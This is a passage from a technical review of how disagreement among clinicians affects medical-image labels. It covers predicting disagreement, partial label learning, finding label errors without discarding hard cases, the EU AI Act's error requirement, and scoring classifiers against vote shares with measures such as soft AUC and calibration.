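Subtracting the second line from the first leaves 2(E[p²] − (E[p])²), which is twice the variance of p among patients who look the same to the program. Here that is 2 × 0.09 = 0.18, the gap between 0.48 and 0.30. The excess disappears only if the hidden information does not affect p. The same argument applies to other common measures of spread, including variance and entropy.

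The theorem doesn't cover datasets in which observers judged the image alone. The direct method may still have an advantage there, since Raghu and colleagues found one in an experiment with artificially blurred photographs, where the program's input included everything that determined the labels. The theorem can't explain that advantage. The reason may be that the direct method is trained on exactly the quantity it has to predict.

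### Results on retinal photographs

Raghu and colleagues tested both methods on photographs graded for diabetic retinopathy. Most photographs had one to three grades, and the researchers used those with more than one. They counted a photograph as disputed if its score was above 0.3, so when two or three doctors had graded it, any disagreement was enough.

The direct method was slightly better than the best classifier-based method at ranking disputed photographs above undisputed ones, with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 78.1% compared with 76.6%. The classifier's AUC had been 73.4% before the researchers retrained its last layers and calibrated it. If the classifier's scores were all too high by the same amount, its AUC wouldn't change, because the ranking would stay the same.

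They also used a smaller set of photographs, most of which had more than ten individual grades as well as an adjudicated one. They ranked these photographs by how far the individual grades were from the adjudicated grade, then tried to reproduce the ranking with less information. The direct method did about as well as a ranking based on the grades of five doctors, and the classifier-based method about as well as one based on four. The rankings based on doctors' grades also used the adjudicated grade, while the programs were given only the photograph. A program that does well in this comparison is good at finding difficult photographs but may not be good at grading them.

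Later work weakens the case for a separate disagreement predictor. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) compares direct predictions of variance with variance calculated from a predicted distribution of ratings. The two performed about equally well when training used a suitable loss, such as the Earth Mover's Distance, which measures how far probability has to move along the scale to turn one distribution into another. A distribution also shows whether people cluster at opposite ends of the scale, which a single score may not show. However, the items on which raters were most strongly opposed were the hardest to predict, and the models often underestimated that opposition.

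Researchers have also extended direct prediction to other tasks. *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?* (2025) describes a network that predicts from a photograph how closely people's outlines of a skin lesion will match. For *CheXthought* (2026), Sharma, Long and colleagues collected readings of 50,312 chest X-rays by 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries. They trained a program to predict from the X-ray where radiologists would disagree with each other and where they would disagree with an AI model.

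### Predictable disagreement and random slips

If doctors made random errors equally often on every photograph, the photographs could not be used to predict disagreement, and the AUC would be about 50%. The retinal result therefore rules out uniformly random errors as the whole explanation. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) similarly treats the result as evidence that features of a case predict disagreement.

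An AUC of 78.1% doesn't mean that slips account for the remaining 21.9%. Suppose that each doctor has a 90% chance of choosing the common answer on half of all images, and a 50% chance on the other half. Two doctors will disagree on 18% of the first group and 50% of the second. A program given each image's group would still have an AUC of only 68%, because it couldn't predict which answer each doctor would choose.

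Disagreement that a program can predict may still be error. A program might learn to recognize tiny lesions that doctors often overlook, and correctly predict that some doctors will miss them. Raghu and colleagues found that their disagreement scores also predicted whether the majority grade would differ from the adjudicated one, with an AUC of 81.0%. If the adjudicated grades are right, the program was partly finding photographs that most doctors graded wrongly. This fits a model in which doctors make more errors on difficult cases at least as well as it fits genuine uncertainty.

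Disagreement may also come from the list of labels. Sharma and colleagues report a kappa of 0.92 for a collapsed lung but only 0.23 for "pleural other" among the 22,712 chest X-rays with at least two readings. "Pleural other" covers thickening, plaques, calcification and scarring of the membrane around the lungs, and radiologists tended to name the specific abnormality instead. Sharma and colleagues conclude that unclear label definitions were the main source of disagreement in their data. A program could learn that radiologists often disagree on X-rays with plaques, even if they all see the plaques and would agree on the label if the category were clearer.

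A program may even be predicting which doctors graded a photograph. If a clinic with an unusual camera sends its photographs to two doctors who apply different thresholds, the program can learn to associate the camera with disagreement. To rule this out, the developer would need to test the program on photographs from that clinic graded by other doctors.

Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict which HealthBench cases would divide physicians. Simple features, such as answer length and the wording of the criterion, gave an AUC of 0.58. Numerical summaries of the full text gave 0.485, no better than chance. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that disagreement may be easier to predict when doctors grade standardized images than when they judge open-ended answers. Nearly every case had only two votes, which limits how well any program could do, and general-purpose text summaries may miss details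 that mattered to the physicians, so the low figures don't show that the physicians were careless.

### Training on a set of candidate diagnoses

A developer can also keep every proposed diagnosis without recording how many observers chose it. In this approach, called partial label learning, each training case has a set of candidate labels, and the correct one is assumed to be among them. *Investigating ECG Diagnosis with Ambiguous Labels using Partial Label Learning* (Rahmani, Hashemi and Etemad, 2025) adapts nine such methods to electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity.

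Suppose one clinician reads a recording as atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, and another as sinus tachycardia, a fast but regular one. The simplest method uses the loss

L = −log(p₁ + p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the network's probabilities for the two candidates. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 have the same loss as outputs of 0.9 and 0.1, because both put all the probability inside the set. A soft label of one half each would push the network towards an even split, whereas this loss leaves it free to favor whichever diagnosis fits what it has learned from other recordings.

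Other methods try to identify the correct candidate during training. One starts by giving the candidates equal weight, then repeatedly resets the weights in proportion to the network's outputs. If the outputs for two candidates are 0.6 and 0.2, their weights become 0.75 and 0.25. This can resolve a disagreement using evidence from similar cases, but it can also reinforce an early mistake, especially if the correct diagnosis is rare.

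Rahmani and colleagues tested the methods on 827 recordings that six clinicians had labeled independently. The clinicians ranged from cardiology experts to a medical student and disagreed on 12.6% of the recordings. The simplest method had a micro-F1 score of 0.779, compared with 0.709 for standard training on the same ambiguous labels. Micro-F1 pools all diagnoses, so common ones count most.

The improvement is less certain than these figures suggest. Results from standard training varied greatly across its three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.129, and three of the nine candidate-label methods scored below it. The simplest method had a higher AUC than standard training in three categories, a lower AUC in three, and the same AUC in atrial fibrillation, where both scored 0.5, no better than guessing. The study also has no comparison with training on vote shares.

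Rahmani and colleagues also created artificial disagreements by adding plausible wrong diagnoses to two larger ECG collections. Most of the methods clearly beat standard training on these collections, but their performance on artificial disagreements poorly predicted their performance on real ones. One method scored 0.754 on one of the collections when the added diagnoses had treatments similar to those for the correct diagnosis, but only 0.523 on the clinicians' actual disagreements.

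In the six-clinician data, every set contained the reference answer because the researchers always included the label from one senior cardiologist. Most developers can't guarantee this. If every observer misses a diagnosis, it won't be in the set, and training will push its probability towards zero. The sets also don't record how many observers chose each candidate. If five clinicians choose atrial fibrillation and the medical student chooses sinus tachycardia, the recording gets the same set as one on which the six split evenly between those two diagnoses.

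## Removing real labelling errors without removing hard cases

A developer who keeps every observer's answer also keeps clerical errors, swapped images and misread reports. These need correcting, but programs that search for wrong labels also flag correct labels on hard cases.

### Defects and differences of judgment in chest X-rays

For the audit in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, two radiologists each reviewed 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, with 20 images for each of six labels. They marked whether they agreed with the label and, if not, proposed another. The table gives the share of labels that each radiologist accepted:

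| Label | MIMIC-CXR, radiologists 1 and 2 | CheXpert, radiologists 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | 85%, 80% | 85%, 75% |
| Enlarged heart | 80%, 95% | 50%, 65% |
| Fluid around the lung | 55%, 70% | 70%, 65% |
| Pneumonia | 45%, 40% | 35%, 15% |
| Collapsed lung | 30%, 40% | 20%, 40% |
| Lung cancer | 15%, 30% | 30%, 40% |

Overall, the radiologists accepted between 49% and 59% of the labels. These figures don't measure the accuracy of the full datasets, where the labels don't occur equally often. For the lung cancer row, the researchers used the datasets' "lung lesion" label to stand for lung cancer, so a radiologist could reject "lung cancer" on an image that did show a lesion. The audit would have caused that mismatch, not the dataset.

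At least one radiologist rejected the label on 71 MIMIC-CXR images and 70 CheXpert images. The researchers then read the original reports. The report matched the radiologist's alternative in 61 and 64 of these cases, and the dataset's label in only 8 and 5. (The MIMIC-CXR categories add up to 74, so the researchers may have counted some images twice.)

One report concluded that there was no definite sign of pneumonia, but the extraction software labeled the image "pneumonia", and both radiologists rejected the label. The label was supposed to record what the report said, so this is an error in collecting the label, whatever disease the patient had. Another report described broken ribs and a small amount of fluid around the lung. One radiologist accepted the label for fluid, while the other saw nothing abnormal. The software had extracted this label correctly, so the disagreement is a difference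 of judgment.

A label can also be wrong when only one of the two radiologists rejects it. They disagreed about the label on 47 images, which leaves about 94 where both rejected it. But the reports contradicted the label in about 125 cases, so around 30 of the disagreements were probably over extraction errors that one radiologist had accepted. Both radiologists knew the label when they judged the image, which may have made them more willing to accept it. Developers should therefore check the report even when a second reader accepts the label.

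### How a program finds suspect labels

Reading every report or image again is rarely practical, so developers use a classifier to choose which labels to check. Many methods look for warning signs during training, such as labels on which the loss stays high. A large network can eventually memorize wrong labels, however, so other methods judge each label with a classifier that hasn't seen it:

1. Divide the dataset into two halves.
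2. Train one classifier on each half.
3. Use each classifier to predict the labels in the other half.
4. Give each label a score, such as the probability that the classifier assigned to it. A label of "benign" gets a score of 0.03 if the classifier gives melanoma a probability of 0.97.
5. Delete the labels with the lowest scores, replace them with the classifier's prediction, or send them to a clinician.

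In *Improving medical annotation quality to decrease labeling burden using stratified noisy cross-validation*, Hsu, Phene and colleagues used a version of this method on retinal photographs graded for glaucoma risk. Their version can keep the proportion of each grade the same in both halves, so that neither half lacks examples of a rare grade. A glaucoma specialist relabeled 1,277 photographs with low scores and agreed with the program rather than the original label more than 85% of the time. The researchers conclude that most low scores reflect mistakes by the original graders.

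Another possible explanation is that a classifier learns the most common opinion about each kind of photograph, and a new specialist is likely to hold that opinion too. If 85% of specialists would call a certain kind of photograph low risk, a new one will agree with the program 85% of the time, even if the other 15% have good reasons for their answer. A new specialist's opinion therefore can't show whether the original grader made a slip. If the developer had deleted all 1,277 labels, it would also have lost as many as 190 that the specialist did not overrule.

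### Why programs also flag hard and rare cases

Suppose 1,000 similar moles each have one label from a randomly chosen dermatologist, and 85% of dermatologists would call a mole like this melanoma. The dataset has about 850 melanoma labels and 150 benign ones, and a well-trained classifier gives each mole a melanoma probability of about 0.85. If the developer deletes every label that the classifier gives a probability below 0.2, this removes all the benign labels. A new classifier trained on the rest will give these moles a melanoma probability near 1. Relabeling the benign cases as melanoma has the same effect.

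A classifier trained on the cleaned dataset therefore assigns a probability close to 100% to diagnoses that 15% of dermatologists would disagree with. This is an improvement if the benign labels were mistakes, but if they were reasonable readings of an ambiguous photograph, the developer has removed the evidence that it was ambiguous.

Removing suspected errors can strip a rare disease from the data even when every label is correct. If 1,000 images look alike to the classifier and 20 of them show a rare cancer, the best probability it can give for cancer is 0.02. All 20 cancer labels then look suspicious. Deleting them pushes that probability towards zero, and the next patient with this cancer is less likely to get a second look. Keeping the proportion of cancers equal in both halves of the data doesn't help, because the cancers are still outnumbered by images that resemble them.

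In *Hierarchical Analysis of Visual COVID-19 Features from Chest Radiographs* (2021), three clinicians labeled 400 chest X-rays. The classifier made errors more often on the images they disagreed about, and the clinicians took longer to label those images. Labeling time might therefore help a developer decide which labels to review first, since a wrong label entered in two seconds is more likely to be a slip than one entered after a minute.

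### Separating errors from difficulty

Ju and colleagues tried to deal with disputed cases and wrong labels separately, using two measures of uncertainty. The first is the disagreement score, 1 − Σ (vote share)², multiplied by the number of votes for the least popular label. Multiplying makes a three-to-three split count as more uncertain than a one-to-one split, but it also makes the result depend on panel size. An image with one dissenting vote in ten scores 1 × 0.18 = 0.18, while an image with ten in a hundred scores 10 × 0.18 = 1.8, although the vote share is the same. The paper's threshold of 0.5 would remove only the second image.

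The second measure applies to the single label that remains after a majority vote. The researchers run each image through the network many times, switching off a different random set of its units each time, and average the outputs. They then calculate the entropy of the average, −Σ mₖ log mₖ, where mₖ is the average probability of diagnosis k. Images with high entropy get less weight in training. But the formula doesn't include the label, so an ambiguous image loses weight even if its label is correct. And if a benign mole is mislabelled as melanoma but the network is confident that it's benign, the entropy is low and the wrong label keeps its full weight.

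Ju and colleagues acknowledge that their filter will still remove some hard cases from rare classes. To limit the damage, they train first on the selected images and gradually increase the influence of the full, weighted dataset. On skin images with many deliberately corrupted labels, a loss function that concentrates on difficult examples gave an AUC of 80.1%. Adding the filter lowered it to 78.8%, which they attribute to the removal of hard images with correct labels. The full method, which brings those images back with reduced weights, reached 81.0%.

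The benefit was less certain with real disagreement. On prostate tissue labeled by up to six pathologists, the method's best F1 score was 83.2%, compared with 81.9% for ordinary training on majority labels. But its average score over the last rounds of training was 79.4%, compared with 80.0% for ordinary training.

*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* adds the label to the calculation. During each pass through the training data, the method calculates the entropy of the network's output for every image. It counts this as positive if the most probable diagnosis matches the label and negative if it doesn't, then adds up the values over all the passes. A hard image with a correct label often starts with negative values and later gains positive ones, while a mislabeled image tends to stay negative.

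To set a threshold, the researchers give some images a made-up diagnosis that is certain to be wrong. They flag any other image whose total is below the average for these. Including the sign raised the F1 score for finding wrong labels from 0.35 to 0.48 when 10% of the labels on skin images were replaced by plausible wrong ones. That score is still low. If the detector missed as many errors as it raised false alarms, about half of its flags would be wrong.

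The paper limits its claims to datasets in which every image has one correct hard label, and a borderline case shows why. Suppose two moles look identical and the network gives each a probability of 0.6 for melanoma and 0.4 for benign, which is an entropy of 0.67. If one dermatologist labeled the first mole melanoma and another labeled the second benign, the first gains 0.67 on every pass and the second loses 0.67. After 150 passes their totals are about +101 and −101, although the images contain the same evidence. When the network gives 99% probability to a different label from the dermatologist's, the image loses only 0.06 per pass. The method can therefore treat a reasonable minority label as more suspicious than one to which the network gives almost no probability.

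The detector did better on CheXpert, with an F1 score of 0.84 for finding errors in labels extracted from reports. But the test counted a label as wrong if it differed from the majority of five radiologists, so the detector got full credit for flagging a label even when two of the five agreed with it. The test also excluded uncertain labels.

Many of the studies reviewed in *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems* also test their methods by adding wrong labels to a dataset. The researchers then know which labels they made wrong, but artificial errors are often easier to find than real ones, and the test includes cases where clinicians stand by conflicting labels only if the original data did.

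### Several dermatologists check each flag

Another approach is to have a program select suspicious cases and clinicians decide whether the labels are wrong. Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023) used this approach to check six public skin datasets in *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks*. Their program learns to represent the images without using the labels, then ranks an image as suspicious if it lies closer to images with a different label than to images with its own. Three experts, one of them a board-certified dermatologist, independently reviewed the images in ranked order.

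Each expert could stop after finding 58 acceptable labels in a row. If 5% of labels were wrong, a run that long would occur only about 5% of the time, since 0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 0.05. This stopping rule made the search for label errors about 12 times faster than checking every image.

The number of confirmed errors depended heavily on how many experts had to agree. Across all six datasets, at least two experts confirmed 93 errors, but all three confirmed only 19. In one dataset of 656 images, the counts were 43 and eight.

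Gröger and colleagues still didn't change the 19 labels. They reported the estimated error rate and removed only duplicates and irrelevant images. Some melanomas lack the usual dark pigment, and experts looking at a photograph may unanimously reject a label that a biopsy has confirmed, so the researchers advise against using visual review to overrule a biopsy or follow-up result. Correcting only the labels that a program flags would also make the test easier for similar programs, because the corrections would mostly affect the images such programs get wrong.

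### Asking annotators to judge their own labels

Conceptually, a label is a collection defect if the person who gave it no longer stands by it, but none of these checks tests for that. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators decided whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one label, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each.

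At least a month later, the same annotators saw all the labels and reasons, including their own, without names, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own reason. In one example, the first sentence gave a price for newspaper inserts that might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second put the price at up to $5. One annotator had decided that the second followed from the first, and gave only the reason "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper." On the second reading, all four annotators rejected that reason, including the one who had written it.

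| | Different labels kept | Labels per sentence pair | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Labels that their authors still accepted | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Labels that most of the other annotators accepted | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

Removing the 129 retracted labels improved agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (like kappa, 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance), but much of the disagreement remained. When the other annotators reviewed the labels, agreement was higher, partly because they rejected labels that the original annotators still defended. The higher agreement therefore doesn't prove that the rejected labels were errors.

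The researchers also tested whether programs could find the retracted labels. Of 100 randomly chosen labels, about 15 would be errors. Of the 100 labels each method ranked as most suspicious, 24 were errors for the best conventional detector, 46 for the language model GPT-4 and 47 for a ranking based on the other annotators' judgments. Most of the other labels GPT-4 selected were valid labels on sentence pairs with more than one defensible answer. GPT-4 was given the annotators' reasons, unlike the conventional detectors, which may explain part of its lead. Newer language models may do better.

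Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used the same dataset to test a statistical model that divides a label into several parts:

label = true value + difficulty of the case + observer's habits + passing slip

Chew and colleagues found evidence for each source of variation. They also developed a test of whether a task is better described by one shared truth or by a separate truth for each annotator. Developers need repeated labels from the same annotator to separate habits from slips.

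Medical researchers have used parts of the VariErr procedure. In the sleep study by Schaekermann and colleagues, technologists gave reasons and reconsidered disputed segments, but they did so during a discussion, so a changed answer could reflect a colleague's influence. Other examples concern medical text and records:

- In *Beyond Majority Vote*, medical experts reviewed disputed reports of factual errors, read the comments and then revised their own judgments. They were a new group and not the people who had given the disputed labels.
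- In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a senior haematologist compared two annotators' answers, evidence and comments. The haematologist gave a final answer and classified each disagreement, separating minor slips from conclusions that would change treatment. The study dropped questions that the haematologist couldn't answer, which may have removed some of the most uncertain ones.
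- In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), physicians recalculated 50 clinical scores whose old and new labels differed most. Only one physician checked each score, and that answer became the final label.

None of these studies asked clinicians to return to their own diagnoses after a delay, judge everyone's reasons anonymously and keep more than one answer. The VariErr method could be used beyond language tasks, although it would cost more with specialists. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second.

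### A procedure for sorting defects from disagreement

A developer can combine these methods as follows:

1. **Check where the label came from.** Compare it with the report, the biopsy result and the patient's file before asking for another opinion. If software has missed the word "no" in one report, correct the software and run it again on all the reports.

2. **Choose cases for review.** Include labels that a program flagged, split votes and a random sample of the rest. The random sample shows how many errors the program missed.

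3. **Show the case again to the observer who labeled it.** Wait at least a month and hide the old label, the program's prediction and the reason for the review. Ask for a diagnosis and a short reason.

4. **Show the observer all the labels and reasons, without names.** Ask whether each reason supports its label, and allow "I don't know" as an answer.

5. **Correct what the observer retracts.** A typical retraction would be "I took dust on the lens for a hemorrhage." If the observer changes the diagnosis but thinks both answers are reasonable, record both, because this is wavering and not a slip.

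6. **Keep what the observer defends.** Store it as one vote among several, with the reason. If a biopsy contradicts it and the classifier is supposed to predict disease, use the biopsy result as the target and keep the vote as a record of what the image looked like.

The review should cover majority labels as well as minority ones, because reviewing only the minority makes the majority look stronger than it is. Suppose 60 of 100 labels on similar moles are "melanoma", and one in ten labels in each group is a slip. If the developer has clinicians recheck only the 40 other labels, four change to "melanoma" and its share rises to 64%. If they recheck all 100, six "melanoma" labels also change, and the share falls to 58%.

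The original observers of a public dataset are often impossible to reach. New observers can add their own votes but can't retract the original ones. The developer can still correct a label that contradicts its source document, but should otherwise keep the old label beside the new ones. Observers may also defend a bias they share, so this procedure doesn't replace comparisons between groups of patients.

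### "Free of errors" in the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the European Union's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act requires the data used in high-risk AI systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors", judged by the system's intended purpose. Recital 67, which explains the article, applies this wording to labels as well. As adopted, the high-risk category includes diagnostic software that needs outside approval as a medical device.

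The Act doesn't define an error or mention disagreement between experts. A "pneumonia" label taken from a report that ruled out pneumonia is an error on any ordinary reading. A minority diagnosis that the clinician defends is harder to classify, because it can accurately record the clinician's opinion but contradict the biopsy result. Article 10 requires developers to state their assumptions about what the data are meant to measure, so they have to decide what the labels represent before they can show that the labels are correct.

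The wording doesn't require developers to delete every disputed case. Doing so could conflict with the requirement for representative data, because doctors will also use the software on patients whose diagnoses clinicians disagree about. A developer who corrects documented defects, keeps defended labels and records the reason for each change can reasonably argue that the data meet both requirements, although regulators and courts may interpret "errors" more strictly.

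## Testing such a classifier and acting on its output

Developers usually test a classifier by counting how often it matches the recorded label on cases that weren't used to train it. If that label is the observers' majority vote, the score depends on how much they agreed as well as on how good the classifier is. Doctors who act on the output also face the risk that it agrees with other doctors but is wrong about the disease.

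### Why accuracy against a majority label misleads

Suppose 60% of radiologists would report an enlarged heart on a certain X-ray, and the test counts that answer as correct. Another equally competent radiologist has only a 60% chance of giving it. Over a whole test, their expected accuracy is the average share of observers who agree with the majority.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, use this result to compare experts with people who guess. If 60% of experts agree on every case, an expert has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring 80 or more out of 100. If 90% agree, the chance is 99%. Someone who tosses a coin averages 50 either way, so the expert's expected lead is 10 points at 60% agreement and 40 points at 90%. With 100 cases, luck typically moves each score by 3 to 5 points, enough to hide much of a 10-point lead.

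The expert's score can be even lower when the panel is small. If 60% of all radiologists favor one answer, the majority of a five-person panel will favor the other 32% of the time. A radiologist outside the panel then matches its majority in 0.68 × 0.6 + 0.32 × 0.4 = 54% of such cases.

Elangovan and colleagues tested their prediction on 500 chest X-rays from CheXpert. Five radiologists supplied the majority label, and three others provided a human comparison. The other three averaged 63% accuracy across the findings on X-rays where the five had split three to two, and 95% where the five were unanimous.

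The researchers then compared the three radiologists with general-purpose AI models. This table shows the results for Google's Gemini 3 on two findings. "Support devices" are objects such as tubes and pacemakers. F1 combines the share of positive answers that are correct with the share of positive cases found.

| Finding and panel vote | X-rays | Accuracy, radiologists | Accuracy, Gemini 3 | F1, radiologists | F1, Gemini 3 |
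|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, 3–2 | 142 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Enlarged heart, 4–1 | 196 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Enlarged heart, 5–0 | 162 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Enlarged heart, all | 500 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Support devices, 3–2 | 50 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Support devices, 4–1 | 105 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Support devices, 5–0 | 345 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
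| Support devices, all | 500 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.78 |

For an enlarged heart, the F1 scores of the model and the radiologists differ by 0.35 on the unanimous X-rays but by only 0.02 overall, so the overall scores make the model look as good as a radiologist. Only six of the 162 unanimous X-rays (3.7%) were positive, however, so a few mistakes can account for the gap. The results for support devices are stronger evidence, because about 158 of the unanimous X-rays were positive. For these devices, radiologists were 26 percentage points more accurate than the model on the unanimous X-rays, compared with five points on the most disputed ones.

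Disputed cases can also hide differences between models. The older Gemini 2.5 appeared better than Gemini 3 on the X-rays that split clinicians three to two, but Gemini 3 was clearly better on the unanimous ones.

Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement, with the number of cases and the share of positives at each level. They also argue that scoring against vote shares instead of a majority label doesn't avoid the problem. This is true of an observer who has to name one diagnosis, since nobody can reliably predict the votes of an evenly divided panel. It is less true of a classifier that outputs probabilities, because scoring against vote shares can give an output of 0.5 a better score than 0.99 when the panel is evenly divided.

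### Which cases and labels the test uses

Some researchers leave disputed cases out when they calculate accuracy. In *An artificial intelligence model of whole-slide pathology specimens*, six dermatopathologists decided whether skin specimens were squamous cell carcinoma. The researchers used the share of votes for carcinoma as a score, but excluded specimens with a three-to-three vote from one accuracy measure because the correct answer "ultimately remained unclear". That measure therefore doesn't reflect performance on evenly split specimens.

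A test can also end up with too many disputed cases. For *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026), the researchers started with 318 cases that three dermatologists had all been able to grade, but kept only the 78 in which each diagnosis could be matched to the dermatologist who gave it. Those 78 had more diagnoses per case and lower confidence than the 240 left out. Dermatologists would probably agree less on such cases, which would make it easier for an AI model to match them.

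The study compares each model with one dermatologist at a time and leaves that dermatologist's answers out of the reference. Otherwise, the dermatologist would be scored partly against their own answers. If 60% of dermatologists favor one of two answers, a member of a three-person panel will agree with the panel's majority 76% of the time, while an equally able dermatologist outside the panel will agree 53% of the time.

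Changing the source of the labels can change which model performs best. Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, asked two consultant radiologists to label 650 chest X-rays from Cambridge without seeing the reports, and to label the reports without seeing the X-rays. A senior radiologist settled disputes about the images. For some diseases, the model that performed best against one set of labels did poorly against the other. The researchers scored the models by area under the ROC curve, so a difference in how common the positive labels were can't by itself explain the change. Neither set is simply correct, because a radiologist writing a report often knows the patient's history and one labeling an isolated image does not. The researchers excluded findings labeled uncertain, so the test doesn't show how the models compare on those.

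According to a summary by Lionetti and colleagues, *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* (Chen, Mermel and Liu, 2021) recommends that when the reference labels depend on judgment, developers measure how well the classifier agrees with them and compare that with how well clinicians agree with each other. A developer who does this avoids claiming that the classifier identifies the disease accurately.

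### Averaging over possible correct answers

In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) developed a way to test a classifier without first choosing one correct label. They applied it to photographs of skin conditions, with 419 possible diagnoses. Dermatologists labelled the photographs with differential diagnoses, which are lists of possible conditions ranked by likelihood, with ties allowed.

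In one example, six dermatologists looked at a dark red growth. Five of them listed melanoma, but only one put it first on its own. Several preferred hemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels. The method works as follows:

1. **Combine the lists.** The simplest rule gives a condition one point for first place, half a point for second and a third for third, and divides the points among tied conditions. Here hemangioma gets 2.83 of the 8.67 points and melanoma gets 2.33, which makes 33% and 27%. Standard testing would record "hemangioma" and discard the rest.

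2. **Allow for doubt about these percentages.** Another six dermatologists would have produced different ones. The researchers therefore use a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely different sets of percentages are, centered on the original set. A reliability setting controls the spread. At a reliability of 10, the 33% for hemangioma typically varies by 14 percentage points, and at 100 by about five.

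3. **Draw samples.** The researchers draw 1,000 sets of percentages for each case. Hemangioma comes first in some sets and melanoma in others.

4. **Score the classifier on every sample and average the results.** One classifier's three most likely diagnoses included hemangioma but not melanoma, so it was right in only 52% of the samples. A second classifier included both and was right in 99%. Against the single label "hemangioma", both would have been counted as correct.

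A more elaborate model of how dermatologists rank conditions raised the first classifier's score from 52% to 70%, so the score depends on the choice of model as well as on the dermatologists.

At a medium reliability setting, the top diagnosis was substantially uncertain in at least a quarter of the test cases. Accuracy varied by up to four percentage points between the most and least favorable samples. When the classifiers had to name the same two or three leading conditions as the dermatologists, their scores fell sharply and the ranking of the four classifiers changed.

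Two dermatologists informally reviewed some of the most uncertain cases. They attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images, and only a few cases to annotators' mistakes. This supports the view that many split votes reflect uncertainty rather than error, although the review was small and both dermatologists already knew the labeling tool.

Nobody knows the right reliability setting for this method, so the researchers report results for a range of settings. Another limit is that the method mainly measures doubt about which condition comes first. If 600 of 1,000 dermatologists chose hemangioma and 400 chose melanoma, hemangioma would come first in nearly every sample, and the case would count as almost certain. The score that compares several leading conditions helps, but a developer who wants to preserve the 60–40 split should score the classifier against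 the vote shares.

### A soft version of AUC

Lionetti and colleagues propose doing that with a version of AUC. Sort the cases from the highest classifier score to the lowest, and let pᵢ be the share of observers who called case i positive. Then

soft AUC = Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)(p₁ + p₂ + … + pᵢ) / (n⁺ n⁻)

where n⁺ is the sum of all the vote shares and n⁻ is the sum of all the values 1 − pᵢ. A case with a vote share of 0.6 counts as 0.6 of a positive case and 0.4 of a negative one.

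Suppose the vote shares for four moles are 1.0 for A, 0.6 for B, 0.4 for C and 0 for D. Both totals are 2. If a classifier ranks the moles in the order A, B, C, D, its score is

(0 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 1.6 + 0.6 × 2.0 + 1.0 × 2.0) / (2 × 2) = 3.84 / 4 = 0.96

Two other classifiers each put one pair in the wrong order:

| Order of moles, most suspicious first | Ordinary AUC, majority labels | Soft AUC |
|---|---|---|
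| A, B, C, D | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| B, A, C, D | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| A, C, B, D | 0.75 | 0.91 |

Ordinary AUC doesn't penalize the second classifier for ranking a disputed mole above a unanimous melanoma, because both have the majority label "melanoma". It heavily penalizes the third for misordering two moles whose vote shares differ by only 0.2. Soft AUC penalizes misordered pairs more when their vote shares are further apart, so it ranks the third classifier above the second.

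Lionetti and colleagues also give a version of the formula that doesn't compare each case with itself. It lowers all three scores here by 0.12 and doesn't change their order. When observers disagree, the maximum score under either version may not be 1. In this example it is 0.96, so a developer can use soft AUC to compare classifiers on the same cases but not across datasets.

The researchers compared four image networks on nine tasks involving skin lesions and chest X-rays. Switching to soft scores often changed which network ranked first, and VGG-16, an old design, moved to the top on several tasks. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the annotations, soft scores gave more stable rankings. The networks were simple, and the researchers trained only a final layer for each task, but rankings also changed when they retrained whole networks and when they compared established CheXpert models.

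These experiments concern only testing. Lionetti and colleagues suggest that training on uncertain labels might improve soft scores, but say that evidence for this "is yet to be collected".

### Calibration against the votes

Soft AUC measures only how well the classifier ranks cases. To test its probabilities, developers often use expected calibration error. They group cases by the classifier's confidence, find the difference between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and average the differences. The label again determines which answers count as correct.

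*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* shows how a correction can improve calibration against majority labels while making it worse against observers' opinions. The test used artificial data with two clear groups of cases and an ambiguous group on which observers split 70–30. The correction, temperature scaling, divides the classifier's raw scores by a number T before converting them into probabilities. Fitting T to majority labels gave 0.62. With two diagnoses, dividing the log odds by 0.62 would turn a probability of 0.80 into 0.90.

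| Calibration error against | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 3.25% | 1.11% |
| Labels drawn from the observers' distribution | 6.26% | 9.64% |

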